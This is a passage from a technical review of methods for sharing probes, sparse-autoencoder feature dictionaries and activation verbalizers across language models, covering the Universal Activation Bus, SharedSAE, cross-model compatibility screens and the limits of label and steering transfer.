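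OLMo's average is 0.007 lower than the source models', entirely because of the bias axis. Over the other eight axes, OLMo averages 0.972 and the source models about 0.965. The geometry of the shared space fits this result. Kim and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each axis and model. Vectors for the same axis had an average cosine of 0.807 in pairs that included OLMo and 0.820 in pairs of source models. Vectors for different axes had a cosine of about zero.

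However, five of the nine axes can hardly reveal a loss, because their positive and negative texts can be told apart by where they come from, the shortcut noted earlier for toxicity. The mathematics, science, factual and toxicity axes each take their positive and negative texts from different datasets, and the sycophancy axis contrasts two conditions of one benchmark. The positive mathematics texts come from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that also supplied 2% of the documents used to fit the bus.

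The other four axes are more informative because both sides of each come from the same dataset. OLMo scores above every source model on harmful requests and sentiment, within the source models' range on anger or joy, and well below that range on bias.

The test is also weak evidence about thresholds, because Kim and colleagues report only AUROC, not accuracy, for the separate yes-or-no probes. The closest evidence is the accuracy of a single classifier that picks which of the nine axes a text belongs to. A shift in OLMo's scores could make this classifier pick the wrong axis, but it was right 95.4% of the time on OLMo, compared with 94.4% to 97.4% on the source models. However, the nine axes differ so much in subject and format that the classifier could stay accurate despite a shift large enough to make a yes-or-no threshold unreliable.

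Reference examples, the simpler label-free method, came close to the bus on mostly the same axes, but the bus did better on the harder emotional ones. Its AUROC on OLMo was 0.968 for sentiment and 0.863 for anger or joy, while Kim and Han's anchor probes averaged 0.88 and 0.77 on the four families that aligned well. The two studies used different models, so some of the difference may come from OLMo.

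### Why is the bias score low?

The bias axis has a misleading name, because its probe separates ambiguous passages from unambiguous ones. The passages come from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one example from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is who is bad at maths, and the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. The unambiguous version adds a sentence in which the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is afraid of failing. Neither version has to express a bias, and the unambiguous one is always longer, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting length.

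OLMo's low score is probably not due to chance. It is 0.10 below that of the worst source model, and with 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. OLMo-2-7B's lack of instruction tuning probably doesn't explain the score by itself either, since the Falcon3 source model is also a base model.

There are at least three possible causes:

- OLMo may represent the distinction less clearly halfway through its layers, in which case its own probe would also score about 0.85.
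- The encoder adapter may have lost the information. A probe on OLMo's raw activations would then do well, but a new one trained on its shared vectors would not.
- The information may have reached the shared space in a slightly different direction. A new probe on OLMo's shared vectors would then do well, and only the old weights would be at fault.

Training two more probes on the existing 200 labelled texts would distinguish these cases, but Kim and colleagues trained per-model probes only for the source models. The other axes lack the same comparison. If OLMo's own probes averaged 0.98, for example, the transferred probes would score about 0.02 lower, even though they look as good as those on the source models.

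Kim and Han's anchor probes had a similar problem with axes built from BBQ. They scored 0.88 for gender and 0.91 for race on Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.97 to 1.00 on Qwen, Mistral and Phi. This makes it somewhat less likely that the fault is specific to the bus, although Kim and Han don't report results for the models' own probes on these axes either.

### How much text does a new model need?

Kim and colleagues connected OLMo several times with different amounts of matched text.

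| Matched positions | Retrieval accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 88.4–89.5% | −0.550 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.696 |
| 30,000 | little change | 0.722 |
| 100,000 | 99.6–99.7% | 0.734 |

Variance explained measures how well the bus reconstructs OLMo's normalised activations. At 3,000 positions, the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average. OLMo's width may be the reason, since an unpenalised linear map overfits easily when there are fewer positions than coordinates, and OLMo has 4,096 coordinates. If so, a wider model would need more text. The run with 3,000 positions also used a smaller batch, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

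Ten thousand positions is a modest requirement, close to the 12,800 passages that Sadeghi and Becker used for their ridge maps. The normalisation seems to need more, since Kim and colleagues estimated it from about 200,000 activations. That text doesn't have to go through the other models, so processing it takes less compute. They didn't rerun the probes at each size, so a retrieval accuracy of 99.6% at 10,000 positions doesn't guarantee that the probes would be as good as they are at 100,000.

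### High retrieval with a poor reconstruction

The bus explains only 73% of the variance in OLMo when OLMo is the newcomer, compared with 97% to 98% for each of the other four models in that role. Most of this gap follows from OLMo's width. A linear decoder reconstructs each normalised OLMo activation from 3,072 numbers, so the reconstructions lie in a subspace with at most 3,072 dimensions. If whitening gives all 4,096 directions in OLMo's activation space the same variance, that subspace can contain at most 3,072/4,096 of the total, or 75%.

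Other wide models come similarly close to their limits:

| New model | Width | 3,072 divided by width | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.734 |

The limit of 0.75 is approximate because Kim and colleagues stop the whitening from fully amplifying directions with very little variance, so those directions count for slightly less than the rest. This is probably how OLMo reached 0.769 in joint training with the other models.

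Whitening makes all directions count about equally, so a quarter of the normalised variance isn't necessarily a quarter of what affects OLMo's predictions. Kim and colleagues found that replacing an OLMo activation with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by only 0.043 nats, while replacing it with zeros raised the loss by 4.5 nats.

Retrieval can succeed even when the reconstruction is poor, because a text's vector only has to be closer to its counterpart than to 3,599 others. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. If unrelated texts were spread out that evenly, a cosine of 0.2 between a vector and its counterpart would be enough to identify the right text.

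A shared probe reads OLMo only through OLMo's encoder, so it needs the encoder to preserve the concept but doesn't need an accurate decoder. A further experiment suggests that OLMo's encoder works better than its decoder. Kim and colleagues converted one model's last-token activation to another model's coordinates, inserted it halfway through the second model and let the remaining layers predict the next token. Activations from OLMo changed the other models' loss by −0.02 to +0.04 nats, about the same as activations from any other model. Activations converted into OLMo's coordinates raised its loss by 0.27 to 0.38 nats.

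This is a lenient test because the receiving model kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens. It also measures general usefulness for prediction, so an encoder could pass it and still lose a particular distinction, such as the one on the bias axis.

### Ten more models, and the choices behind the bus

Kim and colleagues connected ten more models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, to the same frozen bus. Retrieval accuracy on held-out documents was at least 99.9% for every model. Variance explained ranged from 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.59 for Qwen3-14B. The number of parameters doesn't determine the variance explained, since Falcon3-10B reached 0.965.

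Instead of running the full probe test on these models, Kim and colleagues averaged the source models' positive texts for each axis and checked which average was closest to each new text. In all 99 combinations of model and axis, including OLMo's, most texts were closest to the right average. That is an easy standard to meet when the axes come from very different datasets, and the test doesn't compare positive texts with negative ones. All ten models come from the same families as the source models (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon). OLMo is the only new model from another family and the only one with AUROCs for the probes.

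The basic measurements are stable. Three complete training runs with different random seeds had an average retrieval accuracy of 99.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Moving the chosen layer from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the models changed OLMo's variance explained only from 0.771 to 0.762. (Those runs used a different sample of text, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.734 above.)

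Adding source models helped slightly. OLMo's variance explained was 0.712 with Llama and Qwen3 alone, 0.723 with SmolLM2 added and 0.734 with all four. Kim and colleagues tried only one combination of each size, so the gain could depend on which models they added.

None of these checks measured probe accuracy, and variance explained is a poor substitute when the width of the shared space limits it. It is also unclear how much the probes gain from the bus compared with a simpler method. During screening, a plain ridge map from OLMo to Llama-3.2-3B retrieved the right text 98.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues don't report how well Llama's own probes would work on OLMo through that map. This approach would require no shared networks or contrastive training.

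## Can feature dictionaries and text explanations be shared across models too?

A probe detects one concept and needs a few hundred labelled texts, so training a new one for every model is often practical. Tools that read many concepts at once take far more work to build. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. A verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words, can need hundreds of thousands of training examples. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call the burden of repeating this work for every new model a "transparency tax".

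Feature dictionaries and text explanations can both be shared across models. The shared versions do well on broad topics and recurring words, but less well on factual details and on predicting how a feature affects a model's output.

### How a feature dictionary works

Most of the autoencoders in this section are of a type called TopK. For an activation x, a TopK autoencoder computes

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

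x̂ = W_dec·TopK(a) + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each entry of a is the value of one feature. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages where its value is highest and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

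Before ReLU and TopK, each feature is a linear probe whose weights are a row of W_enc. Training finds these weights without labelled data, and labelling the features afterwards gives a large set of ready-made probes.

A simple way to share labels is to train a separate autoencoder for each model and pair up features that are active on the same text. When Ognev and colleagues tried this with four small models, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in another model's dictionary was only 0.45. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds reached only 0.77, so much of the mismatch comes from the training procedure rather than from differences between models.

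### Training one dictionary for four models

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B together. It uses 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature's weights differ between models, but its number stays the same. If feature 8,319 detects the word "free" in Qwen3, it should detect "free" in the other three as well, so one label is enough for all four.

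Training runs the same text through all four models and selects one set of 128 features for all of them, so that the feature numbers correspond across models. As in the bus, each decoder then learns to reconstruct its own model's activation from every encoder's values.

SharedSAE adds up each feature's values across the models' encoders and selects the features with the highest totals. Before adding, it scales each model's list of values to length 1. Without this scaling, one model would dominate the selection, because typical activation lengths differ between models by a factor of about a thousand. In a test with raw values, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. The following example has two models, three features and room for only one active feature.

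| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Raw sum | 4 | 303 | 400 |
| Model A, scaled | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model B, scaled | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Scaled sum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The raw sum selects feature 3, which isn't active in model A, while the scaled sum selects feature 2, which is active in both models. Scaling affects only the selection, and each decoder receives its own encoder's original values.

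A user wants to run one model and read its features without running the other three. An encoder trained only to select features jointly with the others may select them badly alone. SharedSAE therefore uses one random model's values to select the features for all four models in half of the training steps. In a smaller training run, this raised the variance explained for Gemma alone from 0.155 to 0.727.

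### The price of a common numbering

When each model selects its own features, SharedSAE explains 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for dedicated autoencoders. SharedSAE therefore leaves about 17% more variance unexplained. The gap between their scores is smaller when measured by the effect on the models' predictions. On a scale where replacing a model's activations with their average scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 1, replacing them with SharedSAE's reconstruction scores 0.957, compared with 0.963 for dedicated autoencoders.

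SharedSAE can save labelling work. It doesn't save memory, because its 478 million parameters are as many as four dedicated autoencoders of the same size would need. There is also little computation to save, since the full training run takes about four hours on one GPU.

The four models mostly use the features in the same way. When each model selects 128 features on its own for the same token, all four agree on 59 of them on average, compared with about 3 by chance. The same feature's values in two models have a median correlation of 0.79. Training directly rewards this agreement, so it is weaker evidence than agreement on something the loss doesn't reward, such as meaning. But the correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which SharedSAE wasn't trained on, so the agreement isn't just a quirk of the training text.

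### Other ways to share a dictionary

Two earlier designs came from work on images. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced USAE, which encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model's encoder and trains every model's decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from the result. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects features jointly across models, as SharedSAE does, but doesn't balance the models' contributions or train with one model alone. Ognev and colleagues retrained both designs on their four language models.

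Atlas-Alignment reuses an existing feature dictionary instead of training a new one. Puri and colleagues start with Gemma Scope, a labelled autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, and run the same unlabelled text through Gemma and a new model. They then fit a matrix that relates the new model's coordinates to Gemma Scope's features. Of the five fitting methods they tried, an orthogonal map worked best. With Llama-3.1-8B as the new model, a user can pick a feature such as "chess-related terminology" and find the parts of Llama that respond to chess, or steer Llama towards the topic.

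| Method | Selecting features in training | Adding a model later | Variance explained, one model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAE | One random model | No procedure | 0.760 |
| SPARC | Joint vote, unbalanced | No procedure | 0.613 |
| SharedSAE | Balanced vote or one random model | Train a new encoder and decoder | 0.803 |
| Atlas-Alignment | Uses one model's finished dictionary | Fit one matrix | – |

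SPARC's low score comes mainly from Gemma, where it explains only 0.251 of the variance, compared with 0.727 to 0.747 on the other three models. When all four models vote, SPARC's average rises to 0.732, so much of the gap arises because SPARC wasn't trained to work from a single model.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that USAE and SPARC share only the numbering of features, while each model keeps its own direction for each one. The same is true of SharedSAE. Zhu and Luo instead use one set of feature directions for all models, plus a private dictionary for each model. On three image models, the shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. They haven't tested the method on language models.

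Private dictionaries would matter if models had many concepts of their own. Ognev and colleagues found that only 24 of SharedSAE's 32,768 features respond in just one model, and 21 of those belong to Gemma. However, SharedSAE's training favours features that help to reconstruct all four models' activations, so this doesn't show that the models have few concepts of their own. Other researchers train shared dictionaries specifically to find differences between models.

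### Connecting a new model to a finished dictionary

To add a model to SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues freeze all existing parameters and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets. The original models, run on the same text, jointly determine which features should be active. During training, the new model also selects features on its own half of the time.

They trained SharedSAE on three of the four models and then added the fourth, repeating this with each model as the one added. On their own, the added models had an average of 79% of their variance explained. That is 98% of what dedicated autoencoders explain after the same short training run, but only about 95% of what they explain when fully trained. Each addition took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU.

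The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three of every four blocks. The method explained 77.9% of the variance, but only 34.9% without the single-model practice.

This adapter is larger than the bus's. For a model of width 2,048, the new encoder and decoder together have about 134 million weights, compared with 12.6 million for the bus's adapter pair. Ognev and colleagues trained them on millions of matched positions, while the bus needed about 10,000 for near-perfect retrieval.

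A plain linear map may be enough for someone who only wants to read features. Ognev and colleagues tested an Atlas-style map by converting activations from Gemma, a held-out model, to Qwen3's coordinates and using Qwen3's encoder. Reconstruction reached only 69% of the dedicated level, compared with 98% for a trained encoder and decoder. The map preserved the feature values much better. Their median correlation with the other models' values was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the trained encoder.

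### Do the labels carry over?

A shared description of a feature is useful only if it is right in every model. Ognev and colleagues tested whether this holds for 100 randomly sampled features, some common and some rare. A language model wrote one description of each feature, based on the passages where the four models' combined votes were strongest. The researchers scored each description against each model with FADE, an automatic method whose measures include clarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and unambiguous a description is.

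Most descriptions failed, with only 10.6% of the combinations of feature and model reaching a clarity of 0.9. The dedicated autoencoders did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing is not the cause. Many features respond to things that are hard to describe usefully, such as a mixture of "in", "of" and other short words.

Descriptions that worked in one model usually worked in the others. About 17% of the features had a description with a clarity of at least 0.9 in one or more of the four models, and those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four. This average probably overstates the transfer slightly, because it includes the models in which the description reached 0.9.

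A second test gave a more favourable result than the random sample, which showed that few features have good labels. Ognev and colleagues took 90 features and had a separate label written for each model, based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly in that model. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the features. The researchers had picked most of the 90 for being widely used and well correlated between models, so the result shows how well label sharing can work on good features, not typical ones.

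A clearly labelled feature is also of little use if it represents a different concept from the one needed. Ognev and colleagues searched the dictionary for concepts from 13 families that earlier research had reported, such as sentiment and hedging. They accepted a feature only if it distinguished matched pairs of texts in all four models and the passages that activated it most strongly elsewhere also showed the concept. Most candidates failed. The six that passed included one for positive judgements, in both English and French, and one for expressions of doubt such as "perhaps". Someone monitoring for toxicity therefore can't count on finding a feature for it, but can train a probe to detect it directly.

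### The same meaning, a different effect

A feature can represent the same concept in two models but affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues compared features' input and output scores across models. The input score reflects how well a feature detects a pattern in the text, and the output score reflects how much it influences what the model writes. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, while FADE's scores for the clarity of the labels had a correlation of 0.93. A feature's influence on one model's output is therefore only a rough guide to its influence on another's.

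They also added each feature's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose the most. For a typical feature, two models' lists shared 19% of their tokens, compared with none for mismatched features. The true agreement is higher because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a geology feature promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words for the same ideas in Qwen3.

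Steering gave similar results. Adding one of 12 labelled features at its natural strength raised the share of continuations containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Random features changed it by at most 4 points. But features for particular tokens, such as the names of months, never steered any model at any strength, so a feature that detects a word doesn't necessarily cause the model to write it.

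A shared feature only needs to have the same meaning in each model to be useful for monitoring, but anyone who wants to use it to change a model's behaviour should test its effect in each model separately.

### A dictionary in the bus's shared space

Kim and colleagues used a much simpler method to build a shared dictionary from the Universal Activation Bus. The bus already converts every model's activations to a common form, so they trained one ordinary TopK autoencoder on 400,000 shared vectors from the four source models. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and uses the same encoder and decoder for every model.

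The overlap between the features active in two models on the same text was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. The index was about 0.6 for every pair of models, which corresponds to 24 of 32 active features in common. Pairs that included OLMo-2-7B scored just as high, although the autoencoder was not trained on any OLMo activations.

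The reconstructions are less accurate than those of autoencoders trained on each model directly. Inserting them into the models raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the dedicated autoencoders. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94% to 99% of the dedicated autoencoders' usefulness, but their baseline is replacing the activations with zeros, which raises the loss by so much (4.5 to 8.7 nats) that even a several-fold difference between the autoencoders' loss increases has little effect on the percentage.

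The bus paper didn't systematically test whether labels carry over from one model to another. It shows two features, for numbers and nationalities, that respond to the same concept in different models, but these were chosen from the features with the highest overlap. SharedSAE has far better evidence on whether features keep their meaning across models, though adding a model is easier with the bus.

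### A verbalizer with interchangeable adapters

A feature dictionary is limited to the features it contains, while a verbalizer can answer questions nobody planned for, such as what a person's profession was, from the activation alone. Most trained verbalizers explain only the model they came from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, called the decoder, to explain activations from several others.

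An adapter first converts an activation into 64 soft tokens. These are vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the decoder's input, but they don't have to correspond to real words. The decoder receives the soft tokens and a question, never the original text. Training has two stages:

1. With the decoder frozen, the adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which the decoder can reproduce the text that led to the activation.
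2. The adapter and a small set of added decoder weights (a LoRA) learn together to answer about 950,000 questions on short passages.

Zhao and colleagues can add another model by training only a new adapter while keeping the decoder and its LoRA frozen. They compared this with repeating the full training, using Qwen3-4B as the decoder in both cases. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's word sequence matches that of the reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning.

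| Activations from | What they trained | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter only, LoRA from Llama | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter only, LoRA from Qwen | 0.257 | 0.346 |

Training only the adapter did not reduce performance on Qwen and reduced it slightly on Llama. The comparison may not be entirely fair, however, because Zhao and colleagues note that their original run on Qwen's own activations used a smaller LoRA than the default. If the table uses that run, the difference in size could explain why the LoRA from Llama did slightly better on Qwen than Qwen's own, as well as some of the loss when the LoRA from Qwen was used on Llama.

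The shared verbalizer is also competitive with LatentQA, an earlier method in which each model explains its own activations. LatentQA's BERTScore was 0.327 on Qwen and 0.370 on Llama. The adapter-only version scored higher on Qwen and lower on Llama.

### How much comes from the activation?

The decoder can produce a fluent answer from the question and patterns in the training answers, without using the activation. Zhao and colleagues checked this by keeping the trained LoRA and removing the soft tokens. The decoder still did fairly well on classification questions, such as those about a text's tone. It did much worse at recalling facts and summarising the passage, the tasks where the full system gained most from the activation.

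This is a problem for using a verbalizer as a general-purpose detector. Questions about tone or sentiment are the closest to what probes do, but good scores on them provide the least evidence about the activation. A useful evaluation would report the score for every concept with and without the soft tokens.

The answers also often get details wrong. Two language models judged 50 answers per task. For factual questions, they rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details in only 24% to 30%. For summaries, they rated the details at least partly right in 4% to 6%. For a passage reporting that Syria had moved its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, the verbalizer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. An answer like this could direct a person to the right subject, but it would be unreliable evidence of what the text said.

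The default adapter is also large, with about 241 million parameters, and it reads only one layer of one model. Covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 32 adapters totaling 7.7 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama has. Sharing still saves computation when the model under study is much bigger than the decoder. With a 4-billion-parameter decoder, one pass through both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours, compared with 33.6 when a 12-billion-parameter model served as its own decoder. Most of this saving comes from using a smaller decoder and storing the activations in advance, so it doesn't depend on reusing the LoRA.

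### Sending activations to an existing verbalizer

The bus can reuse a verbalizer without training any part of it. Kim and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder built for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. It consists of two models: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have kept much of the activation's information.

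Connecting Qwen2.5-7B to the bus in the usual way makes it possible to convert any connected model's activation through the shared space into Qwen2.5's coordinates. The verbalizer then reads the converted activation as if it were Qwen2.5's own.

To test the descriptions, Kim and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to tell which of the nine behavioural axes a description came from. They trained it only on descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations, then applied it to descriptions of the other models' activations. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

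| Activations from | Right axis | Sentiment texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 100% |
| Four source models | 88.2–94.4% | 92–98% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84.9% | 6% |

OLMo's lower average comes almost entirely from sentiment, where the classifier recognised 3 of 50 texts. On the other eight axes, it recognised 86% to 100% of texts.

The sentiment information was probably still there when OLMo's activations reached the shared space. The bus's nine-way classifier, reading the shared vectors directly, was right on 95.4% of OLMo's 900 test texts. Even if all its mistakes had been on sentiment, it would have recognised at least 59 of the 100 sentiment texts. The loss therefore seems to happen later, either in the conversion to Qwen2.5's coordinates or in the description. Kim and colleagues don't separate the two, but running the nine-way test on the converted activations, before the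 verbalizer reads them, would.

This failure did not show up in the overall measure of quality, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed activation and Qwen2.5's real one. That similarity averaged 0.848 for OLMo, higher than for any of the four source models (0.820 to 0.827) and close to the 0.866 for Qwen2.5's own activations. Anyone who connects a new model to a verbalizer this way needs to test each important concept separately.

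## Which models are similar enough to share a probe?

Kim and colleagues tested the Universal Activation Bus only on preselected models. They screened nine candidates for a good linear map to Llama-3.2-3B, and four passed.

Kim and colleagues compared each candidate model with Llama using a test that needs no labels. They fitted linear maps in both directions with ridge regression, using standardised activations from 40,000 matched positions. They then used these maps to convert activations from 4,096 held-out positions and checked how often the nearest real activation came from the same text. Random guessing would be right 0.02% of the time, and a candidate needed more than 50% to pass.

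| Candidate | Retrieval accuracy | Variance explained, Llama to candidate | Variance explained, candidate to Llama | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.408 | 0.356 | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.345 | 0.444 | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.400 | 0.380 | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.060 | −0.102 | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.044 | −0.052 | Rejected |
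| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.180 | −0.030 | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.100 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.300 | −1.334 | Rejected |

The exact threshold didn't matter, because no candidate scored between 5% and 98%. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. But Kim and colleagues don't report trying to connect the rejected models, so the bus's trained adapters might still work on some of them.

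Most of the rejected models do have some linear relation to Llama. Gemma-3-4B's 1.0%, for example, is about 40 times chance. Llama's activations predict 30% of the variance in Apertus-8B's, almost as much as for OLMo, but the map from Apertus to Llama has more than twice the error of always predicting the average. Ordinary overfitting should not produce an error this large, because a map with about 4,000 inputs, fitted on 40,000 independent positions, would do only about 10% worse than the average even if the two models had nothing in common. A few extreme activation values seem a more likely cause, and if so, clipping them might make Apertus usable.

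### Other methods connect the rejected families

Several studies have succeeded with the families that failed the screen. In Kim and Han's anchor study, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 agreed well with Llama and Qwen, and only Gemma-2-9B did not. Bakker and Louizos's anchored trivia probes also transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. SharedSAE includes Gemma-3-1B, and Zhao and colleagues' verbalizer reads activations from Gemma and Yi models.

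SharedSAE and the verbalizer are weaker evidence of similarity than the anchor results, because both train a large adapter for each model. The verbalizer's adapter has so many parameters that it could probably turn any informative activation into input the decoder can use, even if the models are not similar.

Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Gemma-3-4B failed the screen, but a smaller Gemma-3 model worked in SharedSAE, and Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps worked for the larger Gemma-3-12B.

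The choice of layer is a more plausible explanation. Kim and colleagues read activations from the middle layer of every candidate model, and they tested other depths only on OLMo, which had passed. Kim and Han instead chose the layers where the model families agreed best, although a fixed depth worked about as well.

Normalisation probably matters less, unless extreme values are the problem. All the maps into Llama have the same target, so the normalisation of Llama's activations can't explain why some candidates pass and others fail. The regression can undo any linear rescaling of a candidate's activations, apart from the effect of the penalty.

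Ognev and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-3-1B, described earlier, suggests that a linear map can be good enough for reading concepts from a model in a rejected family, even if a trained adapter reconstructs that model's activations much better.

The most important difference may be how success is measured. For retrieval, a map must distinguish one text from 4,095 others, while a probe needs only one direction to be right. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's map from Gemma-3-12B to Llama fitted truthfulness texts poorly but still transferred the truthfulness probe well. Running Llama's probes on the five rejected models through the screen's own maps would take little compute, but nobody has published such a test. Until someone does, a failed screen is a good reason to expect a poor general-purpose connection, but only weak evidence that a toxicity probe would fail.

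### Five models with different designs

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need a similar design to share a probe. Four of their five models are small transformers: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of using attention to look back at it.

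Researchers averaged each model's final-layer activations over all the tokens of a short text, then fitted a linear map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models. They fitted each map on only 128 texts and tested it on 32 others. The maps found the right text 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best map connected Mamba and SmolLM2, so transfer can work between models with different architectures.

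Gabriel and colleagues also built a shared space by compressing each model's activations to 100 dimensions and rotating all five models towards their common average. This raised average retrieval from 82% to 91% on one set of texts and from 85% to 93% on another. A rotation can't overfit 128 texts as easily as an unrestricted map, which may explain the gain. In the middle layers, however, the rotations reached only 26% to 40%, compared with 56% to 67% for the separate maps.

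These figures can't be compared directly with the bus's screen, because finding the right text among 32 is much easier than finding it among 4,096. If every wrong text had an independent 0.1% chance of ranking above the right one, retrieval accuracy would be 97% in a pool of 32 and only about 2% in a pool of 4,096. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on a few hard texts, so the drop would be smaller. But we can't conclude from a score of 97% in the small pool that Mamba would pass the screen.

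Similarity also depended on the kind of text. A shared space fitted on ordinary prose retrieved commands and lists 90% of the time in pools of ten, but mathematical expressions only 30% of the time, where chance is 10%. In a separate comparison, adding code and non-English text to the fitting data raised accuracy on those types from 45% to 84% and lowered accuracy on the original types by two points. Two models may therefore seem compatible for a probe on prose but not on equations only because the text used to match them contained no equations.

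Models can align well in a shared space that lacks the property someone wants to detect. A question's position in the shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but separating arithmetic from factual questions was enough to produce that result, because Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Within the factual questions, Gabriel and colleagues found no clear evidence that position predicted correctness, although three wrong answers were too few for a sensitive test.

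### Pairs that transfer badly

One small independent experiment on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found weak probe transfer between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experimenter ran 10,000 general texts through both models, chose the most similar pair of layers, and fitted linear maps of varying complexity between them. Transferred probes reached 71% accuracy on whether a news item was about sport and 64% on toxicity, and were close to chance (50%) on sentiment. Transfer worked better between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, where the sport probe reached 97%, close to the 98.6% of the larger model's own probe.

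This is reasonable evidence that transfer is easier within a family, but it covers only one pair of models from different families. That pair includes a Gemma model, and Gemma did badly in both the bus's screen and the anchor study. The fitting may also have been at fault. Maps fitted on the news items themselves gave only 50% on the sport task, compared with 71% for maps fitted on general text, although using text from the task should normally help.

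In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana tested a harder kind of transfer, in which one model writes text through another. They converted one model's final activations and fed them to another model's output head, the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. Two language models graded the output of 34 model pairs from 1 to 10. Eleven pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, and most of the others scored below 2. Large models working normally scored about 6.5 to 7.1.

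For 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the grades correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way. Gemma models failed with every other family, and Mistral-7B failed in both of its pairs. Their tokenizers matched the others' only 15% to 24% of the time. These results agree with the bus's screen on Gemma and Mistral-7B but not on Apertus-8B, because Qwen2.5-7B produced fairly coherent text through Apertus's output head.

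Tokenizers can't be the whole explanation, because transfer from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 while transfer in the other direction scored 1.9. Tokenizers should also matter less for probes, which only have to separate two classes, than for output heads, which have to score every token in a fixed vocabulary.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that models' activations align linearly only in the last one or two layers. Their maps gave 0% accuracy on exam questions at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. But Gorbett and Jana appear to have sent the converted activations straight to the output head, which normally takes input only from the final layer, so even the receiving model's own middle-layer activations might fail that test. The bus's screen is better evidence about the middle layers, where the four models that passed reached about 99% retrieval.

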